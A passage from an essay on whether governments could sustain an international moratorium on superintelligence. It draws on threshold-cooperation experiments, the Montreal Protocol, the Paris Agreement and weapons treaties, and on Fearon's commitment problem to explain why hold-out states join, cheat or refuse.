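Barrett and Dannenberg predicted where cooperation would collapse. A player who withholds an expensive chip saves €1 but loses the 5 cents it would have earned him, a gain of 95 cents. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range 100 chips wide, withholding one chip raises the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which costs him 15 cents on average. If the range is ten chips wide, the average cost is €1.50. The gain equals the average cost at a width of 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips, and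 cooperation did break down between widths of 10 and 20.

Scientists may not need to locate the danger from AI to within a few percent. The critical width is the loss divided by what a player gains from each step towards the threshold, so a loss of €150 would have raised it to about 158 chips, wider than the uncertainty in every version of the game. By this reasoning, a ruler who expects superintelligence to kill him, and values his life far above anything he could gain, might hold back with only a vague idea of where the danger begins. But Barrett and Dannenberg did not test losses above €20, and the gain from taking one more step in AI may also be very large.

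Uncertainty does less damage when people play repeatedly. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell had 240 people at an Australian university play a version of Milinski's game with proposals and pledges. On average, groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, while groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42 percent chance. An earlier experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues gave almost the same figure for uncertain groups. Players in these games could see after each round what the others had paid, which may have helped them keep cooperating.

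Halfway through, Hurlstone and colleagues gave some groups a narrower range, as if scientists had learned more. A range of $84 to $156 did not help. With a range of $108 to $132, the average chance of success rose to 61 percent, but there were only ten groups in each version, so the improvement could be due to luck.

Even then, most groups aimed for the middle of the range, which gave them about an even chance of disaster. They could have eliminated the risk by paying another $2 per player, but only two groups in ten paid enough. Governments that receive a range of estimates from a scientific panel might also aim for the middle.

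All these players knew that every value in the range was equally likely. Governments would have less information than that about AI. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, a 2024 paper, notes that some researchers have found that groups do worse when they do not know the odds, while others have found no significant effect.

### Players who differ, doubt or do not care

Countries differ in wealth far more than the students in these games did. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 324 members of the public, aged 11 to 73, recruited at a fair in Barcelona. In some groups all six players started with €40, and in others their starting money ranged from €20 to €60. Every group reached the €120 target, whereas half of Milinski's groups had failed under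 the same 90 percent risk. It is not clear why the Barcelona groups did so much better. The poorest players gave about 71 percent of their money and the richest about 47 percent.

Vicens and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which cooperation fell when richer players faced less risk than poorer ones. Rich and poor states would face the same risk from a superintelligence that killed everyone, but a government with strong cyber defences might expect to survive a lesser AI disaster better than its neighbours. In the same experiment, players who knew or cared more about climate change contributed more. This is only a correlation, but it fits the worry that a ruler who doubts the danger will leave the work to others.

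Talking does not seem to change the least cooperative players. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes games with groups of different sizes, in which people could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Communication helped willing players persevere when their group fell behind, but committed free riders ignored it. The paper recommends that climate negotiators build on existing goodwill instead of trying to persuade sceptics. That advice makes sense when enthusiasts can make up for what sceptics withhold, which supporters of an AI moratorium can't do if a capable state refuses to join.

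Public criticism also achieves little. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a later experiment by Barrett and a colleague in which "naming and shaming" led players to set higher targets and promise more, but they contributed barely more than before.

Some players may also learn to exploit the rest. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) divided groups of 18 into six "countries" of three players each. The most successful strategies were extortionate, in which a player gives less than his share and relies on the others to make up the difference because they fear failure too. A hold-out state could not make others do its share of restraint, but it could demand major concessions for joining.

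### From students to governments

A student in Magdeburg could lose at most €20, which the researchers had given him, and no player could hide what he had contributed once the game was over. Above all, a player who contributed nothing kept his money but didn't gain the power to dominate the others, which is the main reason a state might break an AI agreement. Fear of death would probably make rulers more careful than students, while rivalry and secrecy would make them more likely to cheat. The laboratory success rates therefore don't indicate how likely a moratorium would be to hold, though the incentives that produced them also apply to governments.

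Timing may also matter. Milinski and other researchers found that people cooperated less when they had to wait several weeks for the reward, and even less when the benefit went to future generations, according to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*. Rulers who expect superintelligence within a few years have more personal reason to act than those who expect it in their grandchildren's lifetimes.

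At the 2015 climate conference in Paris, Valentina Bosetti and colleagues showed policymakers and negotiators a summary of climate models' forecasts and asked them to reconsider their own predictions. They reported in *Nature Climate Change* in 2017 that the officials gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. Business students who saw the same material moved closer to the models. The study tested beliefs rather than cooperation, but it suggests that experiments on students may exaggerate how much a scientific consensus would change a government's views.

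### What governments would need to agree on about AI

Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, how bad it would be and where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg's finding about uncertain losses applies to only part of this disagreement. Their players all knew the odds, and even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the €5.25 that a player could save by shirking when the threshold was 150. Governments can probably cooperate without settling whether a runaway AI would kill a billion people or everyone. They still need similar views on how likely such a catastrophe is, because a government that puts the chance at 1 percent has very different incentives from one that puts it at 90 percent.

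Uncertainty about where the danger begins is a harder problem. Suppose scientists agreed that the danger begins somewhere within the next thousandfold increase in training compute, and is equally likely to begin in each of the three tenfold steps. A government that took the first step would run a one in three risk of catastrophe. To accept that risk, it would have to value success at least half as much as it feared catastrophe.

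But it could take much smaller steps. On the same assumptions, a training run 10 percent larger than the last safe one carries a risk of about 1.4 percent. If rivals are holding back, even a slightly better system might bring a large military or commercial advantage, and a ruler who would never make the whole increase at once could persuade himself to make it in a series of small steps.

### A legal limit in place of a known line

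Scher and colleagues set their limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations deliberately low because nobody knows how much training would make an AI dangerous.

A numerical limit on training runs can give governments a common target in place of scientific knowledge. In the Magdeburg experiment, 56 percent of the players who knew the threshold and the loss contributed exactly 15 chips, an equal share of the 150-chip threshold. Governments can likewise agree on a number without agreeing on the reasons for it, and inspectors can check whether a training run exceeds it.

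But exceeding the limit does not bring the automatic penalty that made the known threshold work. A group that fell one chip short of 150 lost its money, whereas a state that exceeds 10<sup>24</sup> operations comes to no immediate harm. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used about five times that much to train gpt-oss-120b, an open model released in 2025. A lower limit makes everyone safer if all states obey, but it also makes it safer for one state to cheat a little. So a ruler who fears for his life has good reason to want a low limit but much less reason to obey it.

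Barrett jokes that governments could solve the same problem for the climate by building a Doomsday Machine, programmed to cause a catastrophe once greenhouse gases reached a chosen level. He seriously suggests penalising states that stay out. A country that would lose more from trade restrictions than it gains by free-riding will want to join, as long as it expects others to join too.

The members of an AI treaty could instead threaten to restart the race if anyone exceeded the limit. But if the members believed that a race would kill them, a cheat might doubt that they would carry out the threat. A threat to cut off the cheat's supply of chips would be more credible, since carrying it out would not endanger the members' own lives.

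The members would also have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved. Each time, they would have to argue again about where the danger begins, and states that had built their industries around the old limit would have more to lose. They could agree on a schedule of reductions at the start, but only by guessing how quickly algorithms would improve.

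## How hold-out states behaved in earlier treaties

Governments have faced choices over refrigerants, fossil fuels and weapons similar to those that laboratory players face with a few euros at stake. The most encouraging precedent for an AI treaty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country in the world has joined it, including North Korea, Iran and Iraq.

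In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Thomas Greminger (2026), who runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists ozone depletion, climate change and nuclear proliferation among the shared threats that rival states have found ways to tackle. He suggests that a "shared instinct for self-preservation" could make cooperation on AI possible too. But governments did much better on ozone than on climate change or proliferation, and fear for their own survival explains little of the difference.

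### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy this ozone. CFCs are so stable that they drift upwards intact until ultraviolet light splits them. The chlorine they release breaks down ozone in a chain of reactions.

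The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. International talks on limits began in 1981 but went slowly. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed that rich countries would halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998.

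Diplomats finished the Montreal Protocol before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Researchers were still flying instruments through the hole at the time, and an international panel of scientists only concluded in March 1988 that CFCs were probably the main cause. Many commentators credit the discovery of the hole with speeding up the talks, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because they did not know its cause. Both accounts could be right, since the hole alarmed voters whether or not diplomats discussed it.

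Scientific agreement had a larger effect after the signing. The parties set up expert panels and agreed that they could speed up existing cuts without new ratifications. By 1992 rich countries had replaced the 50 percent cut with an almost complete phase-out due by the end of 1995. Dutch and American researchers, whose work the OECD describes, estimated that skin cancer would have quadrupled by 2100 without controls, doubled by then under the original treaty, and would peak at about 10 percent above normal around 2060 under the 1992 rules.

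The Montreal Protocol's original cuts were too weak, but governments had years to discover this and strengthen them. Drafters of an AI treaty could also start with a modest agreement that experts can tighten, though with superintelligence governments might not get a second attempt.

The United States also had an unusually good reason to act. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reports an American government estimate that, even if no other country joined, the cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it almost $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing cancer deaths. No such estimate is possible for superintelligence, since a country that halts development alone is no safer if a rival continues.

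### What brought the ozone hold-outs in

Very few developing countries besides Mexico joined the Montreal Protocol before 1990. They used small amounts of CFCs but expected to need far more as their citizens bought refrigerators, and they saw no reason to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused. China and India, with nearly 40 percent of the world's people between them, could have cancelled out everyone else's cuts. Both made clear they would join only if they got enough money.

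The founders of the Montreal Protocol offered developing countries ten extra years to make the required cuts and threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting them to non-members in 1993. They later banned imports of refrigerators, air conditioners and several other products containing CFCs. The founders also planned to consider a ban on goods made using CFCs but not containing them, which at the time included most electronics.

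In London in 1990, the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. It began with $160 million for three years and another $80 million to cover China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Members still pay into the fund and approved another $695 million in November 2026, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

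South Korea is the clearest example of the trade threat working. It made 52 percent of the CFCs it used in 1990, up from 36 percent in 1989, and could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected the switch away from CFCs to cost far more than the fund would pay. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and staying out of the treaty put its American and European markets at risk. It joined in 1992. A year later, the treaty's technical experts advised that nobody could detect the use of CFCs in electronics at a reasonable cost, and the members dropped the idea of a ban, so South Korea had joined partly because of a threat they could not have carried out.

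The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effects of the measures, but it thinks the fund was critical in bringing in China and India. In its view, the trade rules then made joining worthwhile for almost everyone else, because every new member left a smaller market for those outside. The negotiators disagreed afterwards about the purpose of the trade rules. According to the policy researcher Duncan Brack, some saw them mainly as a way to gain members, while others mainly wanted to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty.

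The timing suggests that scientific agreement was not enough to bring in the holdouts. By 1988 scientists largely agreed on what caused the ozone hole, and the Montreal Protocol already included both the threat of trade restrictions and ten extra years for developing countries to comply. Most developing countries still waited for funding before they joined. Science mattered more in the United States and a few other rich countries, where it persuaded governments to set up the incentives that brought in everyone else.

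The treaty achieved universal ratification in 2009, according to the World Trade Organization. Iran had joined in October 1990, a few months after the London meeting. Iraq joined only in 2008, five years after the fall of Saddam Hussein. The United Nations had imposed a near-total embargo on Iraq for most of the treaty's early years, so members had little trade left that they could threaten to cut off.

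### Cheap substitutes

None of this would have worked so well if CFCs had been hard to replace. In 1986 DuPont, the main American producer, said it could sell substitutes in volume within five years if it had the right incentives. Even so, in 1987 American companies, which had $128 billion worth of equipment that relied on CFCs, insisted that any alternative would be expensive, slow to introduce and worse.

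Many of the replacements turned out to be cheaper than CFCs. Texas Instruments redesigned its electronics production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved more than $300,000 a year. American consumers saved an estimated $165 million a year because manufacturers switched to simple hydrocarbons in spray cans.

Substitutes still help explain why weak or hostile states comply. Libya has been through two civil wars since 2011 and has little capacity to enforce environmental law. It told the treaty's compliance committee that cheaper alternatives had left hardly any equipment on its market that used HCFCs, the milder ozone-destroying chemicals that first replaced CFCs. The Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025) records that such equipment made up only 0.4 percent of the relevant imports through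 one major port.

Advanced AI would be much harder to give up than CFCs. Scher (2025), a member of MIRI's governance team, contrasts a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Annual sales would be a fairer comparison, but Nvidia alone still sold about $130 billion in its 2025 financial year, about 13 times as much as the whole CFC industry.

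The military difference between CFCs and superintelligence matters more than the financial one. Countries that gave up CFCs could still keep their food cold, but no harmless product would give a state the advantages it hopes to get from superintelligence. The closest substitute is existing AI, which Scher's proposal would let countries keep using. That might satisfy a government that mainly wants better hospitals and factories, but it would not satisfy one that wants to dominate its rivals.

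### North Korea and the ozone layer

North Korea joined the Montreal Protocol in January 1995, three months after a deal with the United States eased a crisis over its nuclear programme. The treaty's Multilateral Fund has since approved $23.4 million for the country, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's United Nations office. The amount is small, but few international bodies were offering North Korea new equipment at the time.

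North Korea has broken the Montreal Protocol's rules several times. In 2013 it used 90.6 tonnes of HCFCs (weighted by how much they damage the ozone layer) when its limit was 78, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/15*. The other members accepted its plan to return to compliance and kept helping it. It exceeded its limits again in 2019 and submitted a second plan.

| Year | HCFC use: promised limit | HCFC use: reported | HCFC production: promised limit | HCFC production: reported |
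|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 58.00 | 58.03 | 24.80 | 24.81 |
| 2023 | 33.20 | 57.76 | 0 | 24.77 |
| 2024 | 50.70 | 51.43 | 17.90 | 21.61 |

In November 2025, the members of the Montreal Protocol suspended all trade in HCFCs with North Korea (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXVII/12*). They had never before used a penalty that strong, according to the *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). The committee's ten member countries, which included the United States and Iran, recommended the suspension only months after American bombers had struck Iranian nuclear sites.

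North Korea blamed a complete lack of financial help and technology, and it had a point. The fund's total approvals for the country rose by less than $500,000 between 2014 and the end of 2025, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6* made help with the second plan subject to the Security Council's sanctions. But North Korea also ignored repeated requests to explain its figures.

Still, North Korea has behaved fairly well for a government with its reputation. The other members know about its breaches because it reported them, and in 2021 it admitted to exceeding one limit by a hundredth of a tonne. Friendlier states break the rules too. Israel used 4.33 tonnes in 2024, when its limit was 1.6, and said its armed forces and hospitals had needed the chemicals during the war. The amounts are so small that the ozone layer can recover despite them.

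### The illegal CFC-11

The most serious known violation took place in China and involved CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006, so its concentration in the air should have kept falling steadily as the remaining gas broke down. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that the world was emitting around 13,000 tonnes a year more than before. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not explain the increase, so someone was making new CFC-11.

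The measurements also pointed to a source in the northern hemisphere, because the difference in concentration between the hemispheres had grown, and air samples from Hawaii suggested eastern Asia. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, and traced the winds that had carried polluted air there. They attributed at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly to the area in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

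Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had contacted Chinese foam manufacturers. Eighteen companies in ten provinces confirmed that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative and made good foam. The Chinese government inspected factories, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their pre-2013 level.

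This was a success for the treaty. Foreign scientists proved from outside China's borders that a large violation was taking place there, and the government of a great power stopped it without sanctions. Beijing had little reason to resist, since the culprits were small companies breaking Chinese law to save money on foam. It would probably have cooperated less if the army had owned the factories.

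Each of these steps would be harder under an AI treaty. CFC-11 mixes into the air worldwide, so a country cannot hide large emissions from its neighbours. Satellites can spot a big data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing, and research on better algorithms leaves even less trace. The foam makers had been using CFC-11 for about five years before scientists published their finding. That delay did little damage to the ozone layer, but a secret AI project might do serious harm in much less time.

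The emissions also led the treaty's members and officials to identify a range of weaknesses in how they monitor and enforce its rules, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *2025 EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025).

Russia was still making CFCs in 1996, after the Montreal Protocol's deadline. Smugglers around the world were trading an estimated 20,000 tonnes of ozone-destroying chemicals a year, and *The Economist* reported that in Miami, for a time, only cocaine had a higher street value than CFCs. Foreign donors paid Russia to close its factories, which it did in 2000.

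Overall, the record is excellent. For 2024, 197 parties reported their data, and the committee found no trade with countries outside the treaty. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have also met their first targets for hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that replaced many of the earlier chemicals.

### Climate change

Scientists firmly agree that humans are warming the planet, and nearly every government accepts this. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target for cutting emissions and faces no penalty for missing it or for staying out of the agreement. Joining therefore requires little of a government. North Korea ratified the agreement in 2016.

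Iran, Libya, Yemen and the United States are the four countries outside the Paris Agreement today. Iran and Libya are large oil exporters (Climate Home News, *Which countries have not ratified the Paris climate agreement?*, 2018). The second American withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. President Trump had also taken the country out in 2020, and President Biden brought it back a few months later.

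Earlier in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would also leave the 1992 climate convention, under which the Paris Agreement was made. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program counts 198 countries that have joined the convention. If the United States withdraws, it will be the only UN member outside it, according to Resources for the Future, an American research institute. No other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement.

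One hold-out does not always lead others to leave, even when it is the world's largest economy. But remaining a member requires little. Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026) reports a United Nations projection that the world will probably warm by another 1.2°C even if every country does what it has promised. The United States accounted for 70 percent of last year's increase in global emissions, according to AP's *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). Countries at the annual climate summit in Turkey in November failed to agree on its planned "pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

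American policy may soon change again. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that Democratic politicians went to the summit after winning that month's congressional elections and promised that their country would rejoin "with humility". The atmosphere can recover somewhat from a few years of American absence, but a moratorium on superintelligence might not survive one presidential term in which the leading AI power left and resumed development.

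The ozone and climate agreements differ mostly in cost. Protecting the ozone layer meant replacing one family of chemicals, CFCs, whereas fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with non-members, which the Paris Agreement does not do. Many of the worst effects of warming will come decades from now and fall unequally, so climate change is a less direct test of whether states act in their own interest than a threat to everyone's life would be. But AI resembles fossil fuels more than CFCs in how much governments would have to give up.

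### The Soviet biological weapons programme

No government seriously disputes that anthrax, nerve gas and nuclear bombs are dangerous. If knowing about a danger were enough to make states comply, treaties on these weapons should have been easier to keep than environmental treaties.

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and became one of its three official custodians, along with the United States and Britain. Around the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that secretly worked on biological weapons. Biopreparat and the military and other institutes in the programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Milton Leitenberg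 and Raymond Zilinskas tell the programme's history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

Scientists were among those who asked for the Soviet biological weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading molecular biologist, understood the danger of genetically engineered weapons as well as anyone, and he gave that danger as the reason to invest in them. He convinced the Soviet leadership that genetic engineering could produce much better weapons.

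In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The government continued the program and built a larger anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a moderate AI disaster would make governments more cautious, although Soviet leaders could have believed that a better filter would have prevented the leak.

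Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Foreign inspectors have never gained access to Russia's main military biological sites.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had long believed the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but many Soviet officials assumed this was a lie. Alibek changed his mind when he toured American sites in December 1991 and found them abandoned or converted. Routine inspections might have convinced people like him twenty years earlier, though his superiors may have wanted the weapons anyway.

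### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, because it saw its nerve gas as a counterweight to Israel's nuclear weapons. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held suburban area near Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. President Obama threatened air strikes. Within weeks Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and in October Syria became a party to the convention.

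Bashar al-Assad brought Syria into the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 because keeping his sarin might have led to American missile strikes on his forces, not because he had learned anything new about it. The threat was enough even though it was doubtful, since Obama had asked Congress to approve the strikes and might well have lost the vote.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 foreign ships had carried them away for destruction. But it had not declared everything. International investigators later found that the Syrian government had used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 and chlorine in several other attacks. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights, but Assad stayed in power for more than three years after that.

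The agreement was still worth having, since those 1,300 tonnes could have killed a great many people. Removing most of a chemical stockpile removes most of the danger, but a ruler who surrendered most of his AI chips and kept a hidden data centre and the best algorithms might still be able to endanger everyone.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union made this a condition for supplying nuclear power reactors. The treaty required it to accept inspections within 18 months, but it delayed until 1992. Inspectors then analysed samples from its nuclear site and found that it had probably extracted plutonium more often than it had admitted.

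When international inspectors asked to see more, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. Under a deal with the United States the following year, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

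The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets any member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A state can therefore learn nuclear technology as a member and leave when it is ready to build a weapon. If an AI treaty had a similar clause, a government could keep its chips and researchers together under international supervision, then announce that it was leaving and start training.

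North Korea's leaders never doubted that nuclear weapons were deadly. They wanted them for that reason, as protection against the United States. Over the same years, the government was using foreign money to phase out CFCs, which it could replace with other refrigerants, and reporting its figures to the United Nations. It kept its nuclear programme because it thought its survival depended on it.

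### Comparing the cases

| Agreement | Was the danger accepted? | Who stayed out | What brought them in | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Strong theory at signing, wide agreement from 1988 | Most developing countries until 1990, South Korea until 1992, Iraq until 2008 | Money, trade limits, extra time, cheap substitutes | Excellent overall. Small breaches by North Korea, illegal CFC-11 in China until about 2019 |
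| Paris Agreement (2015) | Yes, by scientists and nearly all governments | Iran, Libya, Yemen and, since January 2026, the United States | Weak obligations (the United States has joined twice and left twice) | Wide membership, weak targets |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Yes | The Soviet Union joined at the start | No pressure needed, as nobody could inspect it | Huge secret weapons programme |
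| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Yes | Syria until 2013 | Threat of American air strikes | Gave up most of its stockpile, then used sarin and chlorine |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Yes | North Korea until 1985 | Soviet offer of reactors | Hid plutonium, left in 2003, built bombs |

Money, trade or the threat of force seems to have done more than scientists' warnings to bring each reluctant state in the table into its treaty. Once they had joined, states mostly kept their promises when this required little sacrifice and broke them when they thought a weapon would make them safer. Complying with the Montreal Protocol was inexpensive, and good measurements were available. The Soviet programme faced no inspectors and seemed to offer a decisive weapon.

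These five agreements are a small sample, and people remember the three on weapons partly because somebody cheated. Most members of the weapons treaties have probably kept them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but only nine have them today. By July 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But cheating that was never discovered does not appear in any table. Historians might still believe that Biopreparat only made medicines if a few defectors had not revealed its work on Soviet biological weapons.

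Many of the states that behaved well never wanted the banned weapon, so their conduct is weak evidence of what a government determined to have it would do. An AI treaty would require states to give up something that several of them are already spending enormous sums to build.

### When a cheater would die too

These earlier treaties could survive a good deal of cheating because no single cheater could have killed everyone. The ozone layer is recovering despite cheating by Russian factories, smugglers in Miami and Chinese foam makers. The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons for about two decades, and luckily the world learned of it from defectors rather than from an epidemic. An AI treaty, however, might fail completely the first time someone broke it.

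Supporters of the self-preservation argument reply that this same difference makes AI the easier case. Scher calls superintelligence "self-destructive" in a way that earlier weapons were not, because it could kill its builders too. On this view, North Korea's bomb is weak evidence of how the country would treat superintelligence, because Kim Jong Un's father expected the bomb to protect him. This is a fair objection to relying heavily on the record, since no ruler in the table broke a treaty believing that this would kill him. The cases therefore cannot show how a ruler who believed that would behave.

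But the reply works only for a ruler who already believes he could not control a superintelligence. A ruler who trusts his engineers to control it would see it much as North Korea saw the bomb, as dangerous mainly to other people. He could then be expected to act as hold-out states did under earlier weapons treaties. Scher himself notes that people do not yet see AI as dangerous in the way they see nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

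The Soviet smallpox program may be the closest precedent for a ruler who builds a weapon that could also harm his own country. Smallpox spreads from person to person and kills about 30 percent of unvaccinated people who catch it, so an attack on America could eventually have reached Moscow. The Soviet Union still produced the virus by the tonne, according to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in its bioweapons program. Soviet planners had a vaccine, intended the weapon for distant targets, and were confident they could control it.

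## Why a convinced government may still refuse to join

Suppose a ruler lacks the Soviet planners' confidence and accepts that superintelligence would probably kill him, whoever built it. He would want everyone to stop trying to build it, but he might still refuse to sign a treaty requiring that. Signing would mean giving something up to foreign governments, and he may have good reason to think that some of them want to remove him.

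### Promises that nobody can enforce

A *commitment problem* arises when a state cannot credibly promise not to exploit a concession later. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that the side that gains strength from a settlement will have reason to demand more afterwards, and no court or police force can stop it. Two sides that understand each other perfectly and both want peace may therefore still fail to agree.

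A weak state might get 40 a year from its dealings with a strong one, partly because its AI programme worries the strong state. The strong state offers it 45 a year to close the programme, which would suit both. But once the programme is closed, the weak state has nothing to bargain with, and the strong state can cut the payment to 20. If the cut comes after the first year, the weak state gets 225 over ten years by accepting and 400 by refusing. It therefore refuses, even though it would get 450 if the strong state kept paying 45.

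A ruler who fears superintelligence may sign even if he expects the strong state to cheat him. Suppose he thinks that the halt will collapse without him, and that there is then a 50 percent chance that everyone dies before he sees any of his 400. Refusing is now worth 200 on average, so he accepts 225. He would refuse if he put the chance of death below about 44 percent. At the 10 percent risk that many experts give, refusing is worth 360, and he will sign only if he expects to receive at least four-fifths of what the strong state promised.

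Yudkowsky and Soares are right that near certainty about the danger could overcome the commitment problem, but only for a ruler who thinks his own signature matters. If he expects the halt to survive without him, he can stay out and keep both the 400 and the safety. And if he expects betrayal to get him killed rather than lose him some money, both joining and refusing could kill him.

Fearon gives the historical example of Finland. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. This led to a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

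Fearon adds that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest concession sharply changes the balance of power. That is mildly encouraging for an AI treaty, because chips come in small units. A state could move a tenth of its chips into monitored sites, wait for a tenth of the promised benefits, and continue only if they arrived. Scher and colleagues also want to introduce their agreement in stages, but a state that has disclosed the locations of its data centres can't make them secret again if the deal breaks down halfway.

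The end of a moratorium poses a harder problem. Powell (2006) argued that a large, rapid shift in power is the basic mechanism behind all of Fearon's commitment problems. Controlled superintelligence would be such a shift, and the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that a state about to get it could provoke an attack because it cannot credibly promise its rivals good behaviour afterwards. A moratorium only postpones this shift, and a laggard that had been promised an equal share when it ended would have no way to enforce the promise.

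Repeated dealings would not help much here, though they often keep states honest. Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim of a betrayal is dead and cannot punish it. Belief in the danger does help, because each man has much less reason to shoot if his gun usually kills whoever fires it. The game then becomes a trust game, and Fearon thinks it farfetched that two or three states would fail to find the better outcome if coordination were their only problem.

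### Libya, Ukraine and Iran

Rulers who distrust American promises do not need theory, because they can point to three countries.

Muammar Gaddafi announced in December 2003 that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States lifted most of its sanctions the next year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. When Libyans rose against him in 2011, he sent his army to crush them. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO aircraft bombed Libyan forces for seven months. In October they hit Gaddafi's convoy as he fled the city of Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him.

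Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up. It sent the last of them to Russia in 1996. In return it received fuel for its power stations, money to dismantle the missiles, and the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. In the memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain had never promised to fight for Ukraine, though they have since sent it many weapons.

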